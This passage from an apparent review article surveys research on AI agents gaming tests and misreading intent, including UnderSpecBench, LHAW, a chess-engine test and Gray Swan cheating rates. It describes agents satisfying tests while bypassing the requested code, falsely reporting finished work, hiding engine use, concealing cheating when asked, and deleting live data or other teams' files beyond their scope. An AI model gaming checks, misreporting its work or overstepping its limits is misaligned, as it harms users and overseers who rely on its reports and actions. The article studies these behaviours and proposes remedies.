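| Yes, with the same warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

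Without the tests, the agent always delivered a real but unfinished library, and the researchers built the pages needed to score it. With the tests, scores were nearly perfect, but in 7 of the 12 runs the page used its own code for at least one function, and the library's version was unused or missing. The exception, a GPT-5.5 run that scored 161, still fits the pattern because the agent never ran the tests.

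Ma and colleagues took a GPT-5.5 run that had passed all 29 resizing tests and replaced the library's resizing code with code that does nothing. All 29 tests still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run whose page actually used the library.

The written task stated the full intention in every run. It asked for a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out one monolithic demonstration, but the agent's score covered only part of this. One GPT-5.5 run ended with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent reported that it had implemented the components.

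Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests contain no flaw. But the behaviour was unintended and scored well, so a training reward based on those 222 tests would have reinforced it.

Libraries written without access to the tests lacked 33 to 74 of the required behaviours, so hiding the tests is not clearly better. In all three runs where Claude had both the tests and the warning, it wrote a complete library that the page actually used. Even then, some quality was lost, because Claude wrote no tests of its own in any run with access to the official ones, but wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access. Three runs per condition are too few to estimate how common these results are.

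### When the instruction leaves something out

Sometimes the agent does lack the information it needs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code or silencing an alarm. Each task has 32 versions of its instruction, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The correct action is the same in all 32.

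A program compares the system before and after each run to check for two kinds of error, both of which can occur in a single action. The agent has acted on the wrong target if it deletes a branch other than the one the user meant. It has exceeded the scope if it does more than the job needs, for example by using a more destructive command on the right branch.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. When the agents acted at all, they made at least one of these errors in 56 to 68 percent of runs. The precision with which the instruction identified the object mattered most:

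| | Object named exactly | Object described most vaguely |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Of those, correct and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Of those, wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Of those, excessive scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

A random choice among four equally plausible objects would also be wrong 75 percent of the time. An agent can't use common sense to work out which of several old branches the user means, but it can see that there are several. It therefore knows enough to stop and ask, though most of the time it guessed instead.

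Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could do more harm, in 64.0 percent of runs when the instruction concerned a shared or live system and 65.5 percent when it concerned a contained one. A cautious engineer would hesitate more before deleting something that customers depend on, and any of these models could probably explain why. Ji and colleagues mention a reported case from 2026 in which an agent working on a test system at the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car rental businesses that relied on it.

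The benchmark let agents act without confirmation on simplified copies of real systems, and it tested mostly small models. User complaints suggest a similar pattern, however. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 43.4 percent of them as overeagerness and only 6.0 percent as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people choose what to post, so these percentages don't measure how often each behavior occurs.

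Long tasks give an agent more chances to find what the user left out, but also more steps to get wrong. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions for tasks that leading models could do. On 100 tasks that involve various tools, the share that Claude Opus 4.5 completed in at least one of three attempts fell from 100 percent to 47 percent. The 100 percent overstates the model's general ability, because the researchers had kept only tasks that it and two other models could complete.

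The effect depended on what was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 37 to 42 percent of the tasks when the missing information concerned the goal, a constraint such as a threshold, or the location of the data, and 92 percent when it concerned background, such as jargon or how a business works. The background group seems to contain only about a dozen tasks. Still, the difference makes sense, because models can fill in much of what people generally take for granted but not a number that only the user knows.

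Vague wording could do more harm than leaving a detail out entirely. Pu and colleagues noticed that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption, whereas a complete omission might alert them that something was missing.

### Whose ability a chess test measures

It can be hard to decide whether an agent has ignored an intention or misread it. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test Dean Valentine devised for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model was told that it was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess" against a leading chess program, and that only a win would score. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing 1, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

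Hoang then changed the wording. The new versions neither mentioned engines nor prohibited any tool.

| Wording of what the test measures | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with a linked paragraph defining it as what you can work out for yourself | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| "your own ability", defined as "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
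| "your own ability", defined as "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Astra lost all five games in the second row, and 9 of the 10 in the third.

Hoang argues that the original result may not have been cheating. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so it could reasonably count the available tools as part of its ability. A person asked to show their ability to do accounts would probably open a spreadsheet. When Hoang ruled out that interpretation, Astra accepted the narrower one even though it meant losing, which an agent willing to do anything for the score would not have done.

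Using the engine was arguably cheating, because a test of chess ability plainly implies choosing your own moves, as Hoang partly concedes. Almost anyone would understand this without a definition. An agent that understood it but treated loose wording as permission would have produced exactly the same table, because it would use the engine while the rule was implicit and stop once the rule was explicit. Astra's silence about the engine fits this account slightly better, but nobody had asked it to describe its method. Asking Astra what METR asked o3, whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, would be more informative than changing the wording again.

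Whichever reading is right, the original test failed to measure what its designer wanted, because twenty games between Stockfish and another program are very weak evidence of how well Astra plays chess. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says of evaluations in general that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

In METR's results, a plain request not to cheat hardly affected o3, while in the table a change of one or two words was nearly enough for Astra. That's encouraging for users who can find the right words, but Hoang found them by trying 41 versions after the problem had appeared. Replying to the post, Brendan Long compared this to making a wish to a genie with every possible phrasing and seeing afterwards which one worked. Someone who uses an agent for real work needs to know before the first attempt that it will do what they intend.

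### How often the newest models cheat

In early December 2026, news reports said the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. The figures below for the Claude, Grok and older Gemini models come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

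| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Developers seem able to reduce this behaviour a great deal, and some have done much more about it than others. A model's release date does not explain the low rates, because the two Gemini 4 models came out in the same month as GPT-6.2.

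Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a score. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Ji and colleagues would call that a wrong target, so the low rates may also reflect better guesses about what other people need.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on an unfinished benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when an added line described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous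 version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 percent to 53 percent.

These results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate in a test that a model can recognise as a test may partly reflect its ability to identify the behaviour the testers want to see. That ability requires an understanding of other people's intentions, which earlier agents lacked.

Asking the model afterwards may also have become less informative than it was with o3. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that the models did not reliably report what they had done. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the computer security tests covered five leading models and that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

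### Longer instructions, questions and better checks

A fuller instruction helps most when its author already knows what could go wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, such as choosing which customers to send the rating link. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely did it anyway. Gaming almost vanished in the sales setting but changed much less in the programming ones. The researchers expect weaker effects in real use, where nobody has a list of the possible exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in realistic computing tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them, so it can measure whether a warning also prevents exploits that its author did not foresee.

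An instruction can also reduce gaming without naming the exploit. In the three settings with impossible tasks, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models what to do if they got stuck, such as skipping the task. In the data entry setting, this reduced gaming to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for every other model. Across all three settings, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, while the others gamed as much as before or slightly more. A clerk given an empty file would know that reporting the problem is acceptable, but some of the models apparently behaved as if it were not, perhaps because their training had never rewarded it.

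When the missing information exists only in the user's head, the agent has to ask. Pu and colleagues gave agents a way to put questions to a simulated user who had the original instructions. These are the results for the 100 tool-using tasks, again counting a task as complete if one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Full instructions | Information removed | Information removed, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
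|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

By asking questions, models recovered roughly half of the performance they had lost to the omissions, and some recovered somewhat more. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 percent of attempts and improved from 69 to 91 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and did not improve.

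Each question an agent asks interrupts the user. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its score for partial progress rose from 39.3 to 64.9 percent. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and scored 56.0 percent. It therefore got about two-thirds of the improvement with fewer than half the questions. The simulated user always knew the answer, but a real user may discover a preference only when the agent asks.

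Agents vary widely in how often they ask the user questions. In UnderSpecBench, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45 percent of runs, and one using DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent. The rate also depends on the agent software. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs with OpenAI's own software and 10.5 percent with another program, possibly because OpenAI's software makes asking an explicit option. Agents asked more as the description of the object became vaguer, but not when the stakes were higher. They seem to ask when they can see a gap in the request that has a few possible answers. Asking would not have prevented o3's exploits, because o3 could already give the answer a user would have given.

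The remaining remedy is to change what training rewards. Ji and colleagues point out that rewarding task completion favours agents that guess. They would reward an agent for asking when the object or scope of a request is unclear and for acting when both are clear. This requires training tasks with deliberate gaps in their instructions, and someone has to decide which gaps a sensible person would ask about. They also suggest having the operating system block destructive commands until a person confirms them, a safeguard that does not depend on the agent's judgment.

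A developer can also have a second model monitor for reward hacking and subtract reward for any it finds. METR warns that this still rewards every hack the monitor misses, and notes that OpenAI has seen models respond to such training by cheating in less visible ways. METR would rather use the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring code, then fix it without penalizing the model. This approach is slower and often requires knowledge of the field to tell a clever solution from a hack. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the search for flaws more routine with a checklist based on eight that recur in tests for agents.

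The tests for the Angular library had no flaws to repair, but they needed an additional check. Ma and colleagues' method of inspection could provide one, with points awarded only if disabling the library makes the tests fail. An experienced programmer might well have suggested this after reading the request. An agent trained with this check would have to put the working code where the user wanted it, but it would still get no points for packaging the library so that others could install it.
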